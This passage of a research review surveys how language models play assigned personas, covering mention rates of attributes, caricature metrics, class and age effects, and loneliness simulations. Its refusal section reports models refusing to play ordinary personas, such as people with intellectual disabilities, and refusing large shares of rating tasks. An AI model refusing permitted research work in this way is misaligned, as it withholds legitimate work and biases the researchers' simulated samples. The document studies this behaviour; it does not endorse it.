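The introductions also share a good deal of structure. Xiao and colleagues compared the first sentences of 500 texts from each model. For Qwen3 4B, 57% of these openings were unique, compared with 96% for MiniMax-M2-Her. Because a name alone can make an opening unique, they also masked names and numbers and looked for the most common remaining pattern. One pattern accounted for 20.5% of the texts by CoSER-Llama-8B and 13.6% of those by Qwen3 4B. No pattern exceeded 7.5% in the other six models.

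Repetitive structure and missing attributes are separate faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average mention rate in the earlier version of the study, at 73%, but also the most repetitive openings, with 29% of its texts beginning with the heading "A Proper Introduction". Llama 3.1 8B covered the same eleven topics, including health, hobbies, religion and politics, in the same order for every persona. Following a fixed list of topics helps a model state more of its attributes but makes its personas sound alike.

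### Personas that models refuse to play

A model leaves out assigned attributes most clearly when it refuses to play the persona at all. HER-32B sometimes refused to play personas with intellectual disabilities, citing its policies against stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups. In another case, a model's response labeled a profile contradictory because it described an accountant with no education who was also highly neurotic and not very agreeable. Xiao and colleagues point out that neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist. An accountant with no education is less plausible, although that persona had passed their consistency check. The researchers give examples of refusals but no rates.

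In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often 16 open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, refused tasks when assigned a persona. Each of the 15 personas had a single attribute, which was a gender, race, religion or disability status. The models refused 1.4% of the time when asked to judge whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% when asked to rate how polite a text was and 14.7% when asked to rate how offensive it was.

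Two old models account for most of that last figure. Llama 2 7B refused to rate offensiveness in 77% of cases and Llama 2 13B in 87%, while the other 14 models averaged about 5%. The rate fell to 6.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1% in Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. In Google's Gemma models, the rate rose from 0.2% in Gemma 7B to 13.2% in Gemma 2 9B.

To find out how many refusals were due to the persona, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues repeated the offensiveness task without one. Llama 2 13B still refused about 75% of the time, so most of its refusals were a reaction to the task. Gemma 2 9B almost never refused without a persona. Across all models and tasks, the refusal rate was highest for Black personas (14.7%), followed by white personas (12.3%). It was 8.4% for transgender women, 4.5% for women and 4.3% for men. Since white personas came second, the models seem to have been reacting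 to any mention of race, not only to minorities.

Even a low refusal rate can distort a simulated population if a model refuses to play some kinds of people more than others. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), several models answered a survey on abortion as 627 women. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, for between 8% and 10% of the personas in each of three runs. It refused most often for personas who were young, less educated, more religious or not white. It refused at least once for 75% of the personas whose race was "Other", compared with 8.1% of the white personas. A researcher who analysed only the completed surveys would therefore have an older, whiter and less religious sample than they had specified.

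Refusals are the clearest evidence that some models leave out assigned attributes. But they mostly occur on sensitive subjects and are rare in the newer Llama and Qwen models, so they cannot explain why models so rarely name class or age.

### What real people leave unsaid

Xiao and colleagues collected no introductions written by people, so their study cannot show whether 23% is a low rate for mentioning class. Most people would not tell a stranger that they are middle-class, and a model that imitated them well would not either. Li and colleagues relied on the same observation when they wrote a persona prompt for simulated computer users. The prompt instructs the model to let its education, patience and circumstances show, but never to label itself with a phrase such as "I am risk-averse", because a real person would not. A model that follows this prompt should therefore have a mention rate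 close to zero.

People also reveal things about themselves without intending to. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people whose age and other characteristics were known from a survey. News and social issues were the subject of 15.3% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over. The subjects people post about are therefore a clue to their age, one that a list of age words would miss.

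The most detailed evidence comes from conversations with ChatGPT. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses chat histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users stated demographic facts about themselves, such as "I am 25" or "as a mother". Llama 3.3 70B then guessed each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

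The table gives the model's F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's guesses for a group that were correct with the share of the group's members it found. The middle column shows the score from guessing the most common answer for everyone.

| Attribute | Most common answer for everyone | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.51 |

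This looks like the order in which personas state their attributes, with country and gender well ahead of age, but that may not be because models state whatever is most apparent in human writing. Gender was easier to guess than age because there were only two options and two thirds of the users were men. Reading the messages improved the score over always guessing the most common answer by 0.24 for gender and 0.28 for age, so by that measure the messages revealed as much about users' age as about their gender.

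Country is well ahead either way, but its score may partly reflect obvious clues, such as many Brazilians writing in Portuguese. Zaman and Garimella say they removed names of places and people, but the message filter they describe targets statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so some place names may have remained.

The main test did not cover class, but 212 of the Indian users also reported their income and how they had voted. The model scored 0.56 for income, 0.54 for age and 0.52 for vote from their ChatGPT histories. Income and age both had four brackets, so those two scores are roughly comparable. Income is not the same as class, and the sample is small, but there is no sign in these results that people's economic position is harder to detect in their writing than their age or politics.

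Zaman and Garimella also examined the messages before filtering and found that 34.5% of 1.24 million contained personal information. Of these, 25.1% were mainly about work or education, 11.0% about location, 5.9% about wealth or salary, 1.5% about politics, 1.5% about age and 0.3% about gender. Users disclosed facts about money more often than their politics, age or gender, whereas the personas named class least often. The comparison is loose because each message received only one label, so "as a mother" might count as family life and not as gender. People also have more reason to mention their salary when they want help with a budget than when they meet someone new.

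A fair comparison needs people and models to do the same task. Researchers could record the attributes of several hundred people and ask them to introduce themselves in writing, using the prompt that Xiao and colleagues gave to their models. Each model would then write an introduction of about the same length from each participant's profile. With 400 people, a rate of around 23% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The models would be naming class too often if only 10% of people named theirs, and leaving it out if 60% did. The same data would show whether personas state their gender too often compared with people.

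The comparison would also need a better measure than a list of keywords. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate how easily a reader could infer a writer's politics, gender, education, income and marital status from a Reddit post, on a five-point scale from "stated" to "none". They needed posts that revealed little about the writer, but the same scale could score introductions written by people and by models.

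Human raters should do at least part of the judging. In the study of ChatGPT histories, Llama 3.3 70B misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Its explanations associated technical subjects with men and contemporary interests with young people. A judge that relies on these stereotypes would recognise a stereotyped persona more easily than a real person, and so would overestimate how faithfully models express their assigned attributes.

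Researchers could test whether a model ignores an attribute or merely leaves it unstated by changing that attribute in a profile, keeping the other 25 the same and asking raters which version produced which text. If raters could tell lower-class from upper-class people by their introductions, but not lower-class from upper-class personas, the model would have dropped class. The test should also include text from later in a conversation, when an attribute present in a persona's introduction may have disappeared. The seven models in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) drifted back towards their default behaviour as dialogues grew longer.

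## The case that models exaggerate the attributes they express

If raters can easily tell a persona's class from its introduction, that may be because the introduction is a caricature. Some researchers think the main failure of persona prompts is that models express their assigned attributes far more strongly than real people do.

Chen and colleagues support this view with survey answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Sonnet overstated the effect of demographics more than the smaller Haiku did. Bang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of their three models, exaggerated party differences the most. However, it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers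 more uniform.

Researchers can check a model's survey answers against those of real respondents. Exaggeration is harder to measure in free text because there is no scale for how strongly a comment expresses its author's identity.

### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, built a scale for measuring caricature and applied it to GPT-4. That model is long obsolete, so the scores don't describe current models, but the definition behind them is still useful. A caricature makes its subject identifiable by exaggerating the features that set the subject apart. A portrayal can be identifiable without being a caricature, since the opinions of some groups really do differ.

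The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 forum comments as a given persona on a given topic, such as a non-binary person on computers and electronics.
2. It also writes two sets of comments for comparison. The default-persona simulation keeps the topic but describes the author only as "a person". The default-topic simulation keeps the persona but names no topic.
3. A classifier tries to tell the persona's comments from those of the default persona. If it does no better than chance, the persona is not identifiable and the comments cannot be a caricature.
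4. The researchers find the words that distinguish the two comparison sets. They convert these words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Subtracting the average for the topic words from the average for the persona words gives an axis that runs from topic to persona.
5. They measure how closely the persona's comments align with this axis.

The final score is

$$\text{exaggeration}=\frac{c_{\text{persona and topic}}-c_{\text{topic only}}}{c_{\text{persona only}}-c_{\text{topic only}}}$$

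where c is the average similarity between a set of comments and the axis. A score of 0 means that the comments are as focused on the topic as those of an unspecified person. A score of 1 means that they read as if GPT-4 had never been told the topic.

Cheng and colleagues tested personas defined by race, gender, politics or age on 30 pairs of topics, with a general and a specific version in each pair. A classifier identified every persona more accurately than chance. Exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. The non-binary persona wrote about identity and LGBTQ+ activism when it was supposed to discuss computers.

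General, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced the most exaggeration. When the researchers made the health topic more specific step by step, exaggeration fell. A vague topic may leave the model with little to write about except the persona.

The score can show that a persona's identity crowds out the topic. But because GPT-4 wrote all the comments, the score can't show that this happens more than in comments by real non-binary people. It also misses some stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low on exaggeration, even though it praised its new vacuum cleaner when given no topic and its comments on other topics also contained gender stereotypes.

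### Racial markers in generated self-descriptions

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, compared personas with people. They asked 126 participants in the United States six open questions about their character, values, skills, aspirations and daily lives. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing people with matching demographics. Some prompts gave only the person's race, while the most detailed also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

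The researchers looked for words that set each group's texts apart from those of White personas or participants. The table shows some of them.

| Group | Distinctive words in the models' texts | Distinctive words in people's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, San Francisco, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
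| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, God, hope |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, business, festival, morals |

The models' words are mostly about ancestry and culture, while people's are mostly about work, interests and beliefs. The human lists are less reliable, because each of these groups had only 21 to 28 participants and one person's interest in anime could have put "anime" on the list. But the contrast appears in all four groups, and the models used racially coded words even when the prompt gave a full profile.

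In an example from the study's preprint (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was given the full profile of a Black woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects. It wrote about her resilience as "the only woman and person of color in the room". The real woman wrote about her five children, her volunteer work and her poor health, and did not mention her race. The profile included her job but not her children or her health, and GPT-4o used the job mainly as the setting for a story about race and gender.

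The models' texts were also too cheerful. A program that rates sentiment from −1 to 1 gave the Hispanic personas an average of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the Hispanic participants. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias", because the flattering tone hides stereotypes such as strength through struggle. The preprint's scores for the other groups make the finding look less racial. White personas scored 0.77 and White participants 0.59, so more than half of the gap for Hispanic personas could come from a general tendency to write cheerfully. The gap for Asian personas was only 0.08, smaller than for White personas.

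Texts within each group were also too similar. When the prompt gave only a race, the average difference in meaning between two texts was 1.68 for White personas but about 1.1 for Asian and American Indian personas. For texts from people, it was between 1.86 and 1.97 in every group.

The researchers also report a "novelty" score, which compares how varied a group's texts are with how varied the whole collection is. They interpret it as showing that the models make racial groups too different from one another, but it does not measure this, since a group can score high just because its texts are all alike. The novelty scores rank the five groups in exactly the reverse order of the variety scores. The evidence that the models exaggerate differences between groups is therefore mainly the vocabulary.

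### A search for stereotyped language that found little

People tend to describe behaviour in more abstract terms when it fits a stereotype. Someone who expects Germans to be punctual might say that a German colleague "is reliable", but that an Italian one "arrived at nine". *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli, 2025) tested whether persona prompts make models write more abstractly.

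The study tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 72B. Each model wrote short texts about people who fitted a stereotype (a German who is always on time), broke it (a German who is not always on time) or had an unrelated trait (a German who hates mice). It did this as an ordinary assistant and as 11 personas, such as a conservative, a socialist and a member of Generation Z.

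The personas changed the wording of the texts but made little difference to how abstract they were. On a concreteness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B's stereotypical descriptions averaged 3.00 when it wrote as an assistant, 3.00 with generational personas and 2.84 with political ones. Most differences in the Qwen models were within 0.05. The models also did not consistently use more abstract language for people who fitted the stereotype. Millennial personas described millennials much as the other generational personas did, although people are thought to stereotype their own group less.

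Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were abstract and therefore stereotyped. This does not follow from the theory they use, which identifies stereotyping by a difference in abstractness between descriptions that fit a stereotype and those that do not. The models' texts were somewhat less concrete than Reddit comments in which people named a stereotype that was true of them, at 3.35. But people describing themselves in a comment may well be more concrete than anyone describing an imaginary German.

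The study is best read as finding no evidence of one kind of exaggeration. Its personas wrote about other people, so it does not contradict the results on racial vocabulary in self-descriptions. When the researchers read 720 of the texts themselves, they did notice recurring themes, including the resilience of marginalised groups.

### Personality traits pushed to extremes

Exaggeration is easier to quantify on a personality test. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations:

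$$d=\frac{M_{\text{high}}-M_{\text{low}}}{s}$$

Here M is a group's average score and s is the typical spread of scores within the groups. If highly extraverted personas average 4 on a five-point scale, less extraverted ones average 2, and s is 0.5, then d is 4.

Xiao and colleagues gave eight models 26-attribute profiles that included a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. The personas then took a 44-item test. To measure how closely each model followed its instructions, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between assigned levels and scores. They also calculated d between the high and low personas, averaged over the five traits.

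| Model | Rank correlation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Every model with a correlation above 0.9 put its high and low personas more than 6 standard deviations apart. In research on people, groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations on such traits, and a difference of 2 counts as huge. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models that follow personas most closely also polarise them the most, since pushing personas to opposite ends of the scale is the easiest way to keep them in the right order.

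The benchmark of 2 makes the exaggeration look worse than it is. It is meant for comparing groups such as men and women, who are not defined by the trait being measured, but these personas were told to be high or low on that trait. If real people's extraversion scores followed a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom thirds would be about 4.1 within-group standard deviations apart, and those of the top and bottom tenths about 8.5.

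How much the models exaggerate therefore depends on what "high" means, which the prompt leaves open. The gap between "high" and "low" for Qwen3 4B is in line with the gap between the top and bottom thirds of real people. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B-A3B played "high" and "low" almost as if they meant the top and bottom tenths, and the other three models with correlations above 0.9 were more extreme than that. Following the instructions doesn't require this much polarisation. Real people sorted into thirds would have a rank correlation of about 0.94 with their level, as high as Qwen3 32B's, but their d would be less than a third as large.

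A large d can also come from too little variation within the groups. Averages on a five-point scale cannot be more than 4 points apart, so a d of 13.7 requires a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points within the groups. Personas with the same level of extraversion must have scored almost identically, even though they differed in age, occupation, country and most other attributes.

### How one text can both omit and exaggerate

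A model can therefore exaggerate one attribute while losing others. Suppose that the retired Nigerian cleaner of 68 with left-wing views introduced herself like this (the text is invented):

> "I carry the wisdom of my ancestors and the rhythm of the talking drum. Like all Nigerians, I am resilient, and family is everything to me."

Her country dominates the text, and her work, class and politics are missing. A keyword count would record that she mentioned her country and not her class, but would miss the exaggeration. The CoMPosT score might detect the exaggeration, but not the omissions. The two failures also reinforce each other, because every sentence about her ancestors takes the place of one about scrubbing floors. If the model did the same for every Nigerian persona, it would overstate both how much Nigerians differ from other people and how alike they are.

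Whether models exaggerate or understate an attribute seems to depend on what else the prompt contains. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, tested Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, and Llama 2 13B on questions about values and personality. They measured how far the models' answers for each country were from the average across all countries, as a percentage of the same distance for real people. When the prompt gave only a country, the models scored between 184% and 501%, so they exaggerated national differences. With detailed personas they scored between 14% and 59%, so they understated those differences.

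These percentages overstate the errors, because the measure changes by a larger proportion than the answers do. Increasing every real difference between countries by 50% raises the measure to between 231% and 254%. The detailed prompts also drew attributes from the same list for every country, which would shrink national differences in any model, because a Kenyan persona was as likely as an Australian one to hold a given belief.

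Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) avoided this problem in *Necessary for What?* by using the profiles of real Americans. They gave eleven open-weight models (7 to 72 billion parameters) up to 15 demographic facts about each person and eight of that person's earlier survey answers. Even with the full profile, the models made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality.

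This counts against the idea that models always exaggerate, but the labels in the prompt still had too much influence. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles among respondents, the differences between groups mostly followed the profile in the prompt rather than the respondent whose earlier answers appeared with it.

### When a visible difference is accurate

A model exaggerates an attribute when it makes the difference between groups larger than it really is, so a strong link between party and vote can be accurate. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 10% of the variance in people's attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% in the models. The models also produced large differences where people show little or none. People with different levels of education differ by less than 5 percentage points on whether the government should take more responsibility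 for providing for everyone, but the gap was 74 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Plenty of real Hispanic people write about their abuelas, so a single persona who does so in free text is not a caricature. The model is exaggerating only if its personas mention abuelas much more often than real people do. The word lists from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues rank words by how well they distinguish the groups, which shows which markers the models overuse. They don't show by how much, because they don't give the share of texts that contain each word.

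## Whether class and age shape what a model writes and answers

Personas seldom name their class or age, but these attributes could still affect a persona's style, its survey answers or the plot of a story about it. Researchers have looked for all three effects and found that class and age change what models produce, but often by the wrong amount and sometimes in the wrong direction.

### What counts as class

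Linguists have studied how class affects language since the 1960s. As Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy recount in *Impoverished Language Technology* (2024), William Labov asked clerks in New York department stores for goods sold on the fourth floor, and found that clerks in higher-status stores dropped their "r" sounds less often.

The store where a clerk worked was a stand-in for the clerk's class, and most later research has used stand-ins too. Cercas Curry and colleagues found only about 20 papers on class in the main archive of language-processing research. Most measured just one or two things, such as income or education, and one used restaurant prices. Measuring class properly takes at least four questions, on matters such as education, income, occupation and family. A simpler method asks people to place themselves on a ladder that represents society. The two methods can disagree, because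 people may rank themselves higher or lower than their income suggests.

Class labels are also ambiguous in persona prompts. "Lower-class" could mean that a persona is poor, left school early or has a low-status job, and the model has to interpret the label.

### How models continue posts by poorer and richer writers

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of class and style in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* They collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from people of lower and higher socioeconomic status. To find the lower-status group, they searched for subjects such as poverty, frugality and benefits. On Reddit, they kept only users who had posted or commented at least ten times across at least three relevant forums. To find the higher-status group, they searched for hobbies such as golf and sailing, because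 wealthy people rarely discuss their wealth. They collected 1,988 lower-status and 1,689 upper-status Reddit posts, each by a different person, and 1,094 video captions.

Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, Qwen3 30B-A3B and GPT-5 each received the first 25 words of a text and had to complete it. There were three prompts:

1. The plainest prompt asked only for a completion.
2. A more explicit one also told the model to keep the style, tone and diction of the opening.
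3. The most explicit one added that the writer was of lower or upper socioeconomic status.

The researchers compared each completion with the rest of the original text on 94 measures. These included 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, counts of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, several measures of length, and measures of style such as how concrete the words are. On Reddit, 31 of the 94 measures differed reliably between the two groups of people. The table shows how the models did on some of these.

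| Feature | Difference among people | Models not told the class | Models told the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs, pronouns and adverbs | More in lower-status posts | Right direction | Right direction, exaggerated |
| Determiners, such as "the" | More in upper-status posts | Mostly right direction | Right direction, larger gap |
| Word length | Longer in upper-status posts | Almost no difference | Exaggerated by all four |
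| Concreteness | Lower-status posts more concrete | Small difference, right direction | Larger difference |
| Nouns | Rates differ | Little difference | Reversed by Mistral and Qwen |
| Words used only once | More in lower-status posts | Difference missed | Reversed by Mistral and Qwen |
| Text length | Lower-status posts longer | Reversed by Mistral and Qwen | Reversed more strongly by both |

The models did best on formality. People in the lower-status group used more verbs, pronouns and adverbs, which make a text less formal, and the models' completions did too. Telling the models to match the opening's style made little difference. Telling them the writer's class had a much larger effect, but it often made the differences between completions larger than those between the two groups of people.

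The models' clearest error is in length. Based on the totals Bassignana and colleagues report, posts by lower-status people averaged about 159 tokens (words or parts of words) and posts by upper-status people about 135. Mistral and Qwen wrote less for lower-status writers and more for upper-status ones. Gemma and GPT-5 wrote about twice as much as people did, whichever prompt they received.

The models also made mistakes with the YouTube captions, which are closer to speech. They reversed the class differences in contractions and in sentences that end with a preposition, both signs of informality. However, all four tended to use indefinite pronouns such as "someone" less often for upper-status speakers, as those speakers did.

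Bassignana and colleagues also conclude that models imitate upper-status style better than lower-status style, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a further test of Gemma alone, with openings of 20, 40, 60 and 80 words. Longer openings barely improved the match, and the advantage for upper-status writers appeared at 80 words. Some posts in this test were only 100 words long, so an 80-word opening left only 20 words of human text for comparison.

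### The problem with inferring class from a subject

Bassignana and colleagues did not know any writer's class. A well-paid engineer may enjoy a forum on frugality, and a bus driver may play golf. A post's subject can also affect its structure, although the researchers argue that their measures do not depend on subject because they concern the structure of language. Someone who needs help with a debt will usually tell a story about themselves, full of "I" and past-tense verbs, while someone who reviews a golf club describes an object. The same person might write both posts, so a model that merely stayed on the subject would seem to be adapting to the writer's class.

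The researchers checked their groups against an earlier finding that people with higher incomes write text that is harder to read. The Reddit posts fitted this pattern on all seven readability formulas, and the difference was statistically significant on six, but it was tiny. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which corresponds to American school grades, the lower-status posts scored 7.04 and the upper-status posts 7.18. The difference in subject matter between the groups could easily explain a gap of that size.

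Sorting people into the wrong class would also make the models look more prone to exaggeration than they are. If a fraction *e* of each group really belongs in the other, the average difference between the groups shrinks:

$$\text{observed gap}=(1-2e)\times\text{true gap}$$

If a fifth of each group were misclassified, the observed gap would be 60% of the true one. A model that reproduced the true gap exactly would then appear to exaggerate it by two thirds.

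The evidence that naming the class affects the writing is stronger, because the models continued the same openings with and without the label. All four used shorter words for lower-status writers and longer ones for upper-status writers when given the label, but words of similar length for both groups without it. So the models associate class with a style of writing, but mostly apply it when told the class. It remains unclear how well that style matches real lower-class and upper-class writing.

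### Class in answers about health and well-being

Surveys that record people's income avoid having to guess their class. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compares the mental-health scores of simulated patients and real adults, where higher scores mean worse symptoms. Real adults with low incomes scored 2.02 points higher than those with high incomes, while the gap among simulated patients was 4.75 points.

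The scores suggest that this apparent caricature of poverty comes mostly from making simulated patients too ill at every income level, and that very little of it is specific to class. Real low-income adults averaged 4.25 points and simulated ones 9.73. Subtracting the two income gaps gives averages of 2.23 for real high-income adults and 4.98 for simulated ones. Simulated patients scored more than twice as high as real people at both ends of the income scale. The ratio of the low-income average to the high-income average was similar in both groups, at about 1.9 in the population and just under 2 in the simulation.

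The low-income persona also mentioned Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. When the comparison group matched the persona on both income and insurance, its average rose from 4.25 to 5.52. Even in this fairer comparison, the simulated patients' average was more than four points too high.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) finds that models shrink the overall spread of well-being but largely preserve its relationship to socioeconomic position. Since Wang, Shan and Ku found that models preserve differences in circumstances better than differences in attitudes, models may predict the circumstances that go with being poor better than they predict what poor people think.

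### Loneliness among the young and the old

A model can take full account of an attribute and still get its effect backwards. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) studies a subject on which survey data conflict with a common stereotype. In a 2022 European Commission survey, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than those aged 65 or over in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, although many people associate loneliness with old age.

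The survey asked how often people lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. Each answer scores 1 for "hardly ever or never", 2 for "some of the time" and 3 for "often", so the total runs from 3 to 9. Li and colleagues put the same questions to Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, with reasoning turned off where possible. Each persona specified only a country, an age group and a date. Each model answered 50 times for every combination of country, age group and prompt wording. The three wordings differed only in how they introduced the task.

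The table shows the average scores for Italy. The last three rows come from a different task, in which the models estimated how the scores of a whole age group were distributed.

| Source | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 or over | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.09 | 4.19 | −0.89 |
| Mistral Small 4, as a persona | 4.80 | 6.03 | +1.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, as a persona | 5.33 | 5.98 | +0.65 |
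| DeepSeek V4 Flash, as a persona | 4.27 | 3.41 | −0.86 |
| Mistral Small 4, estimating | 4.74 | 4.78 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating | 4.95 | 4.10 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimating | 4.44 | 4.13 | −0.31 |

The error in the age gap is the error for older people minus the error for younger people. With *m* for the model's average and *h* for the human one,

$$\text{gap error}=(m_{\text{old}}-h_{\text{old}})-(m_{\text{young}}-h_{\text{young}})$$

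For Mistral, this is (6.03 − 4.19) − (4.80 − 5.09) = 1.84 + 0.29 = 2.13 points on a scale only 6 points wide. Nearly all of the error comes from portraying older Italians as too lonely. The same is true of Terra, whose error is 1.79 − 0.24 = 1.55 points.

For Italians, DeepSeek's error in the loneliness gap between the two age groups is only 0.04 points (−0.78 + 0.82). The model understated loneliness by about 0.8 points in both groups, and these errors cancel in the gap. Anyone who checked only the gap would think the simulation was almost perfect.

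Mistral also reversed the order in France and Poland, and Terra reversed it in Poland. These reversals, like those in Italy, occurred with all three wordings. In Sweden, Mistral's older and younger personas were about equally lonely. Terra had the right order on average in France and Sweden, but its gaps were too small: −0.23 in France, compared with a real gap of −1.00, and −0.47 in Sweden, compared with −1.30. DeepSeek had the right order in every country, but its averages for both age groups were always too low.

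Some of these averages combine results that vary widely with the wording of the prompt. For Sweden, Terra produced a gap of −1.70 when the prompt began "Answer the following survey as one adult", but +0.90 when it began "Take the perspective of one adult". A researcher who tried only one of these wordings could have reached either conclusion about the model, depending on which one they chose.

Stating the age often made the answers less accurate. When Li and colleagues removed the sentence about age, Mistral's single average for Italian adults differed from the real averages for the two age groups by a mean of 0.45 points. With the age stated, the mean error rose to 1.06. Mistral's errors also rose in the other three countries, while DeepSeek's fell in all four. Terra's rose in France and Poland, fell in Sweden and hardly changed in Italy. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and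 country, any single figure between the two real averages would have been at least as accurate for both groups as the personas' answers were.

Terra's estimates for Italy were much better than its personas' answers and came close to the true gap between age groups. Terra evidently had information about this gap that it did not use when answering as one person. The survey was already public, so its results may have been in Terra's training data. The two tasks also required different answer formats, which could explain part of the improvement. Mistral's estimates were also better than its personas' answers, but showed almost no difference between the age groups.

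The data are incomplete for DeepSeek, which gave only 41 to 44 usable answers out of 50 in each country for older adults under one of the three wordings. Several of the discarded answers contained low scores, so its older personas may have been even less lonely than the averages suggest. In a second human sample, from online panels that people had chosen to join, the gap in France was only −0.52. But younger adults were lonelier in all four countries in both human samples, so the choice of sample does not affect the finding that Mistral and Terra reversed the order.

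The reversals fit the stereotype of the lonely pensioner, although Li and colleagues note that their experiment cannot show whether the stereotype caused the reversals. They are also evidence against the view that models ignore age. Adding one sentence about age created a gap of more than a point between Mistral's Italian personas, which was larger than the real gap and in the opposite direction.

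### Older people in generated stories

Loneliness also comes up in the stories that models write about older people. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B write 594 stories of about 500 words on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking, debt and making friends. A third of the prompts asked for a story "for an older adult", a third "for a younger adult" and a third just "for a person". Claude Opus 5.5 recorded each main character's age, who helped them and who solved their problem. The researchers also read a selection of the stories about younger and older adults.

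The main characters had a median age of 72 in the stories for older adults, 23 in those for younger adults and 30 when the prompt gave no age. In the stories with no specified age, only 6% of the characters were between 40 and 59. Fifteen characters were 60 or over, all of them from Gemini. If models also default to young characters when they play personas, a simulated population whose prompts omit age will be much too young.

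The older characters' social lives often centered on people they had lost. In one story, a widower's home was like a museum, and in another, a woman's husband had died and her children had left. When younger characters were lonely, it was usually because they had moved or were shy. Technology helped older characters stay independent, while it gave younger ones new opportunities. A younger person helped the main character in about 55% of the stories about older adults, and someone of the same age did so in only 8%.

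It is less clear that the stories portrayed older characters as helpless. Older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of the stories, compared with 57% for younger characters, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found subtler signs of stereotyping in how the stories described success. The sentence about Margaret in the study's title praises her ambition, but the phrase "despite her age" implies that ambition is unusual in an older person.

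The older characters could also be strikingly alike. Gemini called 64 of its 66 older main characters Arthur.

Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that "for an older adult" might describe the reader instead of the main character, but the median character age of 72 suggests that the models mostly wrote about older characters. A more serious limitation is that the study included no stories by human authors. Widowhood is more common at 72 than at 23, and many people get help with their phones from a grandchild. The study therefore shows that the models associate certain themes with age, but not that they overuse them. The models were also writing about older people, and writing as an older person may produce different results.

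### A seven-year-old who wants coffee

Language models can fail to act the age they are assigned. Chu, Terhorst and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior*, used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate a small town whose residents work, talk and decide where to eat. A seven-year-old resident asked for coffee when tired, and lacked a child's curiosity and emotional tone. Elderly residents were hardly distinguishable from middle-aged ones. Chu and colleagues suspect this is because people aged about 18 to 45 wrote most of the text that such models learn from.

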